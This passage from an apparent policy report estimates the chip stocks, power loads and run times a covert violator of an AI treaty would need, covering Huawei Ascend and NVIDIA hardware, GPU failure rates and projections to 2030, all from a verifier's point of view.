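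Huawei has changed its plans once since 2025, when Xu described a single Ascend 960 due at the end of 2027. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), the company now says the 960 is three quarters ahead of schedule. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) puts the launch of the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and that of a second version, the 960PR, in the third. DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026) lists the new specifications as preliminary.

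Huawei announced in September 2026 that large systems of Ascend 950 chips were in commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that the company would rent out clusters of them in China from 30 September and elsewhere from 30 November.

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips and are increasing production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing output, so the other firms together produce roughly a quarter as much as Huawei. A verifier would have to rate each of their chip models separately, using the same method.

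### Chips and days for 10^25 FLOP

The next table applies the training-time formula to the Ascend chips, first at the 40% utilisation used for Nvidia's chips and then at 30%. As before, it assumes that shorter formats speed up 70% of each training step.

| Chip and format | Chips for 90 days, at 40% | Chips for 90 days, at 30% | Days with 10,000 chips, at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, 16 bits | 8,040 | 10,700 | 96 |
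| 910C, 16 bits | 4,020 | 5,360 | 48 |
| 950, 16 bits | 6,430 | 8,570 | 77 |
| 950, FP8 | 4,180 | 5,570 | 50 |
| 950, FP4 | 3,050 | 4,070 | 37 |
| 960DT, FP4 | 1,530 | 2,040 | 18 |
| H100, 16 bits | 3,250 | 4,330 | 39 |
| B200, FP4 | 680 | 910 | 8 |

A 950 training in FP8 is about as fast as a 910C training in 16 bits. Huawei's own forecast implies that the newer chip is slightly slower. Xu said that a system of 8,192 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as one of 384 910Cs. The larger system has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 80% of the work of a 910C. Some of that loss probably comes from connecting so many chips, and the forecast predates the finished system by a year. Still, a verifier should not assume that a newer Ascend chip trains faster.

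The 950PR is also a more capable training chip than its intended use suggests. With 16-bit arithmetic, it needs about 310 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach its peak speed, only slightly more than a B200, and large matrix multiplications perform far more operations per byte. The 950PR would lose time in steps limited by memory speed. Even so, a register of training chips that excluded it would miss half of Huawei's 2026 output.

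### Large runs on Ascend chips and a reported failure

The 30% utilisation figure comes from *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which describes training a large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reports performance comparable to DeepSeek-R1. At that utilisation, 6,000 Ascend 910Cs would complete 10^25 FLOP in about 80 days, just inside the warning window.

Nvidia's chips do not always achieve higher utilisation. In Nvidia's tests, DeepSeek-V3 reached 37% of the H100's 16-bit peak using FP8, and the B300 runs described earlier reached 18–29%. Ascend utilisation also improved quickly once engineers worked on it. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that changes to the training system raised utilisation by a relative 35% on a smaller model, enough to shorten a run on the same chips by about a quarter.

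Developers outside Huawei have had less success training on its chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even after Huawei sent its own engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI says the Ascend chips are difficult to use because of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes these difficulties in more detail. Its engineers had to make twelve changes to the source code before two large models answered correctly on 16 Ascend 910 cards. They also had to turn off several features that would have sped up the models, and the cards kept developing faults. The study covers the use of finished models, but such faults would disrupt a training run on thousands of cards more, because one failed card can stop all the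 others.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that further training of an existing model went more smoothly. Its developers adapted DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 910Cs, and all 800 training steps finished without a numerical error. But the run processed about 840 million tokens, while training a large model from scratch takes trillions.

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, says software was the main obstacle but that this has changed over the past 18 months. DeepSeek has released tools that make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use. HiSilicon has an interest in making this claim, but a government planning a covert run could call on Huawei's engineers, so it would probably do better than an ordinary customer. A cautious verifier should use the 40% column and treat 30% as the central estimate.

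Training in 4 bits would shorten the time further. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests HiF4, Huawei's 4-bit format, with at least 75% of the training computation in FP4. The loss stayed within about 1% of full-precision training, roughly half the gap with MXFP4. According to Xu's keynote, the 950 supports MXFP4 and the 960 adds HiF4. Owners of 950s would have to accept a somewhat worse model or train it for longer, so the 950's FP4 row in the table is slightly optimistic.

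### CloudMatrix 384 and its cost in power

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 cloud service runs on systems of 384 910C chips, each spread over 16 racks. Copper cables connect the chips within a rack and optical fibres connect the racks, so each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others even when all of them transmit at once. Nvidia's GB200 rack gives each of its 72 chips more than twice that bandwidth, but a developer who needs more than 72 chips has to connect racks over a network that is about nine times slower.

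In 16-bit arithmetic, the Huawei system reaches 300 PFLOPS and the GB200 rack reaches 180, so the Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast with 5.3 times as many chips. It also has about 49 terabytes of memory, compared with 14 in the GB200 rack, so a large model fits easily in the memory of chips connected by the fast network.

Xu's keynote includes speeds and memory sizes but no power ratings, so power use has to be estimated. The A100 is a useful basis because TSMC makes it on a 7-nanometre process similar to the 910C's. An A100 server draws up to 812 W per chip, and the 910C has about 1.6 times as much processor silicon as the A100. If power rises in proportion, each 910C accounts for about 1.3 kW, and the 384-chip CloudMatrix system draws about 500 kW. A GB200 rack draws 120–130 kW, so CloudMatrix would use four times the power for 1.7 times the speed, or about 2.4 times as much energy per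 operation.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter, but it is fairly safe to say that the Huawei system is less efficient than the GB200 rack. To match the rack's efficiency, it would have to draw only about 210 kW, or less than 550 W per chip including each chip's share of the servers and network. Even the much smaller A100 draws more than that when its share is included.

| 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits | Chips | Racks | Site load (MW) |
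|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, 40% utilisation | 4,020 | About 170 | 6.3 |
| 910C, 30% utilisation | 5,360 | About 220 | 8.4 |
| H100, 40% utilisation | 3,250 | 102 | 5.0 |
| B200, 40% utilisation | 1,430 | 20 | 3.1 |

At 30% utilisation, the 910C site would draw close to 10 MW, the level above which satellite images seem to reveal data centres reliably. A violator using domestic chips would therefore have to hide a larger building and electricity load than one using B200s.

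Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and occupies 1,000 square metres. One SuperPoD could complete 10^25 FLOP in about 61 days in FP8 at 30% utilisation. Reaching 30% may be harder than in the smaller system because the chips cannot all communicate at full speed at once. Huawei arranges them in eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips per rack, and traffic between groups can become congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures needed to tell how much this matters.

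### Production and its limits

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 figure on how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
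| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

In total, these chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The two figures agree, but the Journal's comes from Huawei and is not an independent count.

Sources disagree more about the memory. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, will devote six times as many wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 as it did a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project, and the company's most advanced HBM is reportedly still in an early production run. Without the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would fall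 to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100-equivalents. But Huawei ships chips with HBM of its own design and does not say who makes that memory.

Huawei is also short of good processor dies. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the foundry that Huawei increasingly relies on, therefore fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Rubin. Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random,

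share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size: if 70% of 137 mm² smartphone chips were good, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would be. The same formula gives about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. Ignoring the wafer's edges and packaging losses, one wafer would yield about nine 910C chips or 31 of the 950, and the 950s together would have twice the 16-bit speed of the 910Cs. SMIC's real defect rate may be quite different, but the higher output per wafer explains why Huawei would replace the 910C with the slower 950.

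Epoch AI expects the stock of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That would leave China far behind in a commercial race, but it matters much less for a covert run, because the 3,250 H100-equivalents needed for 10^25 FLOP would be about a third of a percent of one year's production.

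### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to ServerNews, Beijing's present caution dates from 2025, when a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip led officials to push companies towards domestic chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the faster H200. Under the US rule of January 2026, Nvidia can sell China at most half as many H200s as it sells for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

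US officials have approved far more chips than have arrived. By 11 May 2026, they had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that 272,000 of these were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July a US official told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China.

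China was holding up most of the imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries under Chinese licences came in August and that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

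Ten thousand H200s could complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, so one of these companies alone already has three times the minimum stock. CNA's sources also say about 600,000 more H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. If China let them in, it would gain computing power equal to about two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and only small amounts in the quarter before. If that revenue came from 600,000 chips, each sold for about $4,000, yet an eight-chip H200 server sells for about $900,000 in mainland China. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

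### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can do this kind of cross-check on Nvidia because it publishes its revenue and needs a licence for each sale. Much less information is available on Huawei's production, so Epoch AI had to infer it from memory supplies, a teardown of one chip and the monthly revenue of two distributors suspected of smuggling. It calls the smuggling part of the estimate highly speculative. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is some 500,000 more than the central estimate, a difference of about 150 times the minimum stock needed for 10^25 FLOP.

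Figures for chips in use also fall short of estimated production. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, which would contain about 384,000 chips if all were full size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. The other 220,000 or so are probably in ordinary servers, but a verifier would need to inspect them.

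The 910C's slower speed does not make up for the uncertainty about how many chips Huawei makes. Replacing H100s with 910Cs at 30% utilisation makes a run about 65% longer, so a violator needs roughly 2,100 more chips to finish in the same 90 days. But an error of 1% in the estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is 15,000 chips.

Inspectors would do better to count processor dies where they are made, since Huawei will have to get nearly all of its dies from SMIC once its stock from TSMC runs out. Tracking HBM works for Nvidia's chips because so few companies produce it, but it would miss Huawei's 950PR, which probably uses a kind of memory that CXMT also makes in large quantities for phones. However, inspectors can enter SMIC's factories only with China's consent, while the US government can demand Nvidia's sales records under its own laws.

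## How long stockpiled chips stay usable

Production figures show how many chips a party could have hidden, but not how many still work. Probably no more than 3% to 9% of chips in constant use fail each year, so at least 64% to 86% of a hidden stock would still work after five years. A training run on the remaining chips would take 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as on the original stock. A company may replace its chips sooner because newer ones do more work for the money, but a state that ignores cost can use its chips until they break. Long runs on old chips also become more worthwhile if an agreement slows progress in hardware and algorithms.

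### Three meanings of a chip's lifetime

A chip's physical life ends when it no longer calculates reliably and nobody can repair it. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner depreciates it, or spreads its purchase price across the accounts. Suppose a company bought an H100 for $30,000, Epoch AI's estimate of the price in 2023, and depreciated it evenly over five years. The company would record a cost of $6,000 a year and then value the chip at zero, even though it would still be as fast as when it was new.

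A chip becomes economically obsolete when its owner would do better to spend money on a newer one. This can happen quickly. Epoch AI estimates that peak performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. By the end of that period, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.3 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s.

Only physical failure limits a state that ignores cost. Old chips use more electricity for the same run, but they can still finish it.

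### Failures in large fleets

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chips ran for a combined total of about 2,420 years, so these 220 interruptions amount to about 9 per 100 chips a year. The percentage the paper prints for faulty GPUs works out to only 126 cases, which would lower the rate to about 8 per 100.

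A training run can be interrupted without losing a chip. When one chip stops, the whole run usually has to restart from a saved copy of the model, even if that chip needs only a reset. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with about 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits and HBM caused 30% of these interruptions, or about 3 per 100 chips a year if each server held eight chips. Meta had also become stricter about removing misbehaving GPUs, so the number of chips it took out of service may have fallen by less than the interruption rate. One faulty server can cause many interruptions.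 In this job, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of data from 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The H100s were not yet in regular service. The most failure-prone component was a small processor that helps manage the GPU. Its faults nearly always ended the user's job, but restarting the server cleared them, which took 23 hours in one case. The GPUs can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare.

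Two older supercomputers provide better evidence of permanent losses. Both used NVIDIA's K20X GPUs, and most of one machine's GPUs came from the same manufacturing batch as the other's. Bode, King and colleagues report in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* that the operators of one of them, Blue Waters, replaced only 123 of its roughly 4,200 GPUs in more than eight years, or about 0.4% a year. Only about a third of GPU faults required a new GPU. If the same share applied to Meta's interruptions, permanent losses would be about 3% a year in the Llama 3 run and 1% in the later job.

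Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fared much worse. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, report few failures among its 18,688 GPUs until the middle of 2015, two and a half years after it began operating. At the peak, 12 of its single-GPU servers failed each day, equivalent to 23% a year. The operators had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* traces the failures to corrosion of a resistor on the circuit board, not to the chips themselves, and finds that they were more common where GPUs ran hotter or were used more heavily.

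| Fleet | GPUs | What the rate counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | 16,384 H100s | Interruptions from faulty GPUs or HBM | 9% |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | Interruptions from GPU computing faults or HBM | 3% |
| Blue Waters | About 4,200 K20Xs | Replaced GPUs | 0.4% |
| Titan at its worst | 18,688 K20Xs | Servers lost | 23% |

### Do GPUs fail after five years?

Failure data from Blue Waters and Meta don't support the claim, sometimes made in debates about AI agreements, that most GPUs break after about five years of use. For half of a stock to fail in that time, the annual failure rate would have to be about 14%. Blue Waters lost less than 3% of its GPUs in eight years, and Meta's annual rate was 9% even with every interruption counted as a dead chip. Titan's rate did exceed 14% at its worst.

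*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses a pessimistic figure. It assumes that computing hardware depreciates by 30% a year because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That average probably covers only the GPUs that failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the Titan data, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, so 78% had no recorded failure. The operators removed many of these before they could fail, so the 78% overstates survival. But even if the GPUs had been in service for only three years on average, the failure rate would have been about 7% a year. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years, which suggests a longer average service time and a rate closer to 4%.

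Five years is therefore a poor general estimate of when GPUs break, although a bad batch or a hot building could make it accurate for a particular stock. The older machines are an imperfect guide to modern chips. The K20X had no HBM, and HBM was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's later job. Also, no one has yet run H100s for as long as the GPUs in Blue Waters ran.

### A stock that nobody can replenish

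If a party cannot obtain new chips and the existing ones fail at a constant rate, the stock shrinks exponentially:

N(t) = N0 × e^(−kt)

If a stockpile starts with N0 working chips and loses them at an annual rate k, N0·e^(−kt) still work after t years. At 9% a year, e^(−0.45), or 64%, still work after five years. Training on the remaining chips takes e^(kt) times as long as on the full stockpile, or 1.57 times as long in this example.

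The table applies the formula to 3,250 H100s, which can complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. The 3% and 9% rates match those in Meta's two jobs, and the 15% rate allows for poor conditions or a defect.

| Annual loss rate | Still working after five years | Time for 10^25 FLOP after five years | H100s needed at the start to have 3,250 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 105 days | 3,780 |
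| 9% | 64% | 141 days | 5,100 |
| 15% | 47% | 191 days | 6,880 |

More chips fail during the run itself, but this adds at most about 4% to these times.

A party that hid exactly the minimum stock would soon miss the 90-day window, but a party with a reserve could wait for years. The time until a stock falls to the minimum is

t = ln(N0 ÷ minimum stock) ÷ k

For 10,000 H100s, this is 7.5 years at a loss rate of 15% and 12.5 years at 9%. At 3% the formula gives 37 years, but the failure rate can't be expected to stay constant for nearly that long.

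Failure rates usually start high, fall as operators remove defective parts, and rise again as the equipment wears out. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, notes that new clusters are more likely to contain faulty GPUs. A verifier who assumed that the failure rate of a cluster's first months would hold for five years would probably overestimate the losses. In Blue Waters, GPU failures became more common with age, but only modestly.

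A high loss rate is the optimistic assumption for a verifier, because it leaves fewer hidden chips. The cautious choice is 3% or less.

Better algorithms can also outweigh the loss of chips to failure. If they reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.5 each year, a stock losing 15% of its chips a year still becomes 29% more useful each year. An agreement cannot rely on failures to make a hidden stock useless unless it also restrains research on algorithms.

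### Storage, spares and repair

These failure rates come from chips in service. Chips in storage avoid the heat and heavy use associated with Titan's failures, so they may last longer. But Blue Waters' GPUs did much less work from 2020 and their failure rate barely changed, so Bode and colleagues conclude that age mattered more than load. None of these studies followed chips in storage, so a cautious verifier should assume that unused chips do not deteriorate.

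A hidden cluster also needs spare chips so the run does not have to wait for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a language model trained on 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week. Its developers kept four backup servers for the 60 in use, a reserve of 7%. Cui and colleagues estimate that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs to cover failures. This would raise the minimum stock for 10^25 FLOP from 3,250 H100s to between 3,410 and 3,900.

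Failures are less disruptive in a small cluster. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and lose ten minutes to each restart, leaving 44% of the time for training. At the per-GPU interruption rate in Meta's later job, a run on 3,250 H100s would be interrupted about once a day, so restarts of similar length would waste less than 1% of the time.

Old equipment can stay in service after its manufacturer stops making parts. The supplier of the Blue Waters supercomputer had stopped producing that type of machine more than five years earlier, but it provided complete racks retired by other customers for spares. Broken chips and servers can therefore still matter to a verifier. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

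A chip would also keep working after its software updates ended. Interruptions in the Blue Waters supercomputer became less frequent as its software matured and updates became rare. A party could keep using old drivers and training software, although it might have to adapt new training methods to them itself.

### When waiting beats starting

A chip may become too slow to be worth using for a long run before it breaks. A developer who waits a year can start with better chips and algorithms, and may overtake a run already under way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this effect to calculate how long a run can sensibly last.

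Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, buys chips on date S and trains until a deadline T. If the performance a dollar buys grows at a rate g, then

total computation ∝ e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting later increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g. If more time than that remains, a short delay gains more from better chips than it loses in training time. Algorithms and budgets also improve with time, so their growth rates are added to the hardware rate:

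longest sensible run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses recent factors of 1.37 for hardware performance per dollar, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending. The rates are therefore 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67 a year. The longest sensible run is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.

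Suppose an agreement slows annual growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for spending. Converted to continuous rates, these add up to 0.49 per year, and the limit rises to about two years. Algorithms account for most of the remaining growth. If progress in algorithms stopped entirely, the limit would exceed 11 years.

| Assumption | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Longest sensible run |
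|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Recent growth without the spending term | 1.35× | 3× | Left out | 8.6 months |
| Slower growth under an agreement | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 2.0 years |
| Hidden stock with no new chips | None | 1.5× | None | 2.5 years |

The second row is Epoch AI's update. It leaves out spending because developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so they don't have to wait for a larger budget. The last row applies to a party that can neither buy nor smuggle chips after the agreement begins, and whose only reason to wait is therefore better algorithms.

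The rule gives a rough upper limit on the length of a run but describes developers' decisions poorly. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that past runs exceeded only the shortest of the model's limits, but that the data do not support its account of how researchers choose a run's length. According to a reply to the post, developers do mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release, but a limit of about a year should still apply while progress remains fast. A covert developer has no customers to lose by waiting, but it must consider the risk of discovery, which the rule leaves out.

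Slower progress gives a violator more time to finish a training run, so it needs fewer chips. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, completing 10^25 FLOP within the 4.5-month limit takes about 2,140 H100s. Over two years, it takes about 400, at a site drawing 0.6 MW. The other parties would have those two years to find the site, eight times the 90-day window, but a search designed for stocks of 3,250 H100s could miss a stock of 400.

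A freeze on progress keeps old chips useful for longer. At recent growth rates, a two-year run on H100s would make little sense, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. Under a strict freeze, no later run would overtake it, so the owner could keep training until too many chips failed or someone found the site.

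## Projecting the minimum stock to 2030

Without a freeze, each new generation of chips will lower the minimum stock further. In 2030, a party will probably need 130 to 250 of NVIDIA's latest chips to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits, compared with 800 Rubins now. Training in FP4 would lower that to between 50 and 100. Algorithms may improve much faster than chips, and better algorithms also make a hidden stock of old chips more useful.

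### What manufacturers have announced

NVIDIA's published plans stop at 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. NVIDIA releases a new design about every two years and an upgraded version in between. Feynman will use stacked dies, but the roadmap does not include its speed. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) also predicts a Feynman Ultra, which NVIDIA has not announced.

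NVIDIA planned to make Rubin Ultra twice as fast as Rubin by putting four processor dies in each package instead of two. Converge Digest reported that NVIDIA promised 15,000 PFLOPS for a rack with 576 dies, or 104 PFLOPS per package. In the same announcement, NVIDIA listed Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for inference, so the speed per die would hardly have changed. Both figures are almost certainly FP4 inference speeds. For FP4 training, NVIDIA lists only 35 PFLOPS for Rubin.

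NVIDIA may have dropped its plan to put four dies in each package. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that NVIDIA switched to two dies because the larger package was too hard to manufacture. That would roughly halve the speed of each package. Wccftech expects NVIDIA to compensate by mounting more packages on each board. If it does, an inspector who counts boards would notice no change.

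SemiAnalysis also says that the Kyber rack, which was to hold Rubin Ultra, has been delayed from 2027 to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to a circuit board that NVIDIA cannot yet build in quantity. NVIDIA also dropped a stopgap that joined two current racks, after cloud customers objected. The delay limits how many chips can share the fastest connections but does not slow the chips themselves, so it affects the minimum stock only through utilisation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the roadmap was on track.

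Specifications can also fall after a chip goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that NVIDIA cut Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and its chip-to-chip bandwidth from 3.6 to 3.0. Rubin now needs about 208 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, which is still fewer than the 281 a B200 needs, so the cut should slow 16-bit training only slightly.

| Chip | Date | Published speed per package | Status in November 2026 |
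|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 4 PFLOPS at 16 bits, 35 in FP4 training | Shipping |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra | 2027 | About 104 PFLOPS, FP4 inference | Reportedly cut to two dies, about half the speed |
| NVIDIA Feynman | 2028 | None | Announced |
| NVIDIA Rubin HPC | 2028 | None | Announced, for scientific computing |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | Up to 40 PFLOPS in FP4 | Shipping |
| AMD MI500 | Second half of 2027 | None | Date reported by Wccftech |
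| Google TPU 8t | 2026 | 12.6 PFLOPS at 4 bits | Announced |

A chip's 16-bit training speed is hard to estimate from its 4-bit speed, as AMD's current chip shows. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*, gives the MI455X's speed as up to 40 PFLOPS in FP4. If speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, the chip reaches 10 PFLOPS at 16 bits, and 320 of them could complete 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the ratio of FP4 to 16-bit speed is instead the same as in NVIDIA's Rubin, the chip reaches only 4.6 PFLOPS and the minimum stock is about 700. Both totals are below the 800 Rubins the same run needs. Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (2026) says AMD began shipping the chip in racks of 72 in September.

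Google's figure for the TPU 8t has the same gap. In December 2025, Amazon announced Trainium4, a chip it designs for its own data centres, and compared its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds with Trainium3's. The projection uses NVIDIA's chips because neither Google nor Amazon has published a schedule of chip speeds to 2030, and Huawei's announced chips remain well behind NVIDIA's.

### Two projections

The first projection follows the roadmap and assumes that NVIDIA releases new designs in 2028 and 2030, each raising 16-bit speed by a factor of 1.8, as Rubin did over the B200. In the two-die version, Rubin Ultra is no faster than Rubin. In the four-die version, NVIDIA doubles the number of dies in 2027, as first planned, and keeps the larger package afterwards.

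The second projection applies Rahman's long-run trend of 36% a year to Rubin's speed:

minimum stock in year t = 800 ÷ 1.36^(t − 2026)

| Year | Two-die roadmap, 10^25 FLOP | Four-die roadmap, 10^25 FLOP | 36% trend, 10^25 FLOP | Range for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 2027 | 800 | 400 | 590 | 4,000–8,000 |
| 2028 | 450 | 230 | 430 | 2,300–4,500 |
| 2029 | 450 | 230 | 320 | 2,300–4,500 |
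| 2030 | 250 | 130 | 240 | 1,300–2,500 |

By 2030, the trend and the two-die roadmap give nearly the same result. The growth rate of NVIDIA's leading chips since the A100, about 53% a year, would give a minimum stock of about 150, which is also within the range.

The four-die version should stay in the projection even if SemiAnalysis is right about Rubin Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) reports that Rubin HPC will have more than 50,000 of NVIDIA's general-purpose cores, up from Rubin's 28,672. A package with only two Rubin dies could not hold that many, so NVIDIA may still be planning larger packages.

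Epoch AI's newer trend, growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar, helps estimate what a violator can afford but not how many chips it must hide. The growth was also uneven, with performance per dollar staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell. A smooth trend that is about right over four years can therefore be badly wrong for a single year.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the two-die roadmap's 250 chips for 10^25 FLOP in 2030.

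| Changed assumption | Minimum stock in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 250 |
| Both new designs arrive a year late | 450 |
| Utilisation of 25% instead of 40% | 410 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 200 |
| Four dies per package | 130 |
| FP4, speeding up 70% of each training step | 100 |
| FP4, speeding up 90% of each training step | 50 |

The number format makes the largest difference. The FP4 rows assume that future chips, like Rubin, will run 4-bit arithmetic about nine times as fast as 16-bit. The last row also assumes that engineers find ways to shorten the steps that FP4 does not speed up. If each chip also had four dies, the minimum stock would be about 25 chips. A run on 100 chips would fit in two of today's 72-chip racks.

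Memory will probably not prevent this. NVIDIA originally planned to put 1 terabyte in each Rubin Ultra package, enough for 11 packages to hold a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with its optimiser state. The two-die version would have half as much memory per package, so about 22 packages would be needed.

A party may not get the newest chips in the year they come out. NVIDIA sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin systems in their first quarter, but the research firm TrendForce, cited in Exame's *A Nvidia perdeu o fundador e US$ 600 bilhões em uma semana* (2026), expects Rubin to reach large volumes only during 2027. The estimates for a given year may therefore describe what a violator could realistically gather a year later.

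### Better algorithms lower the threshold that matters

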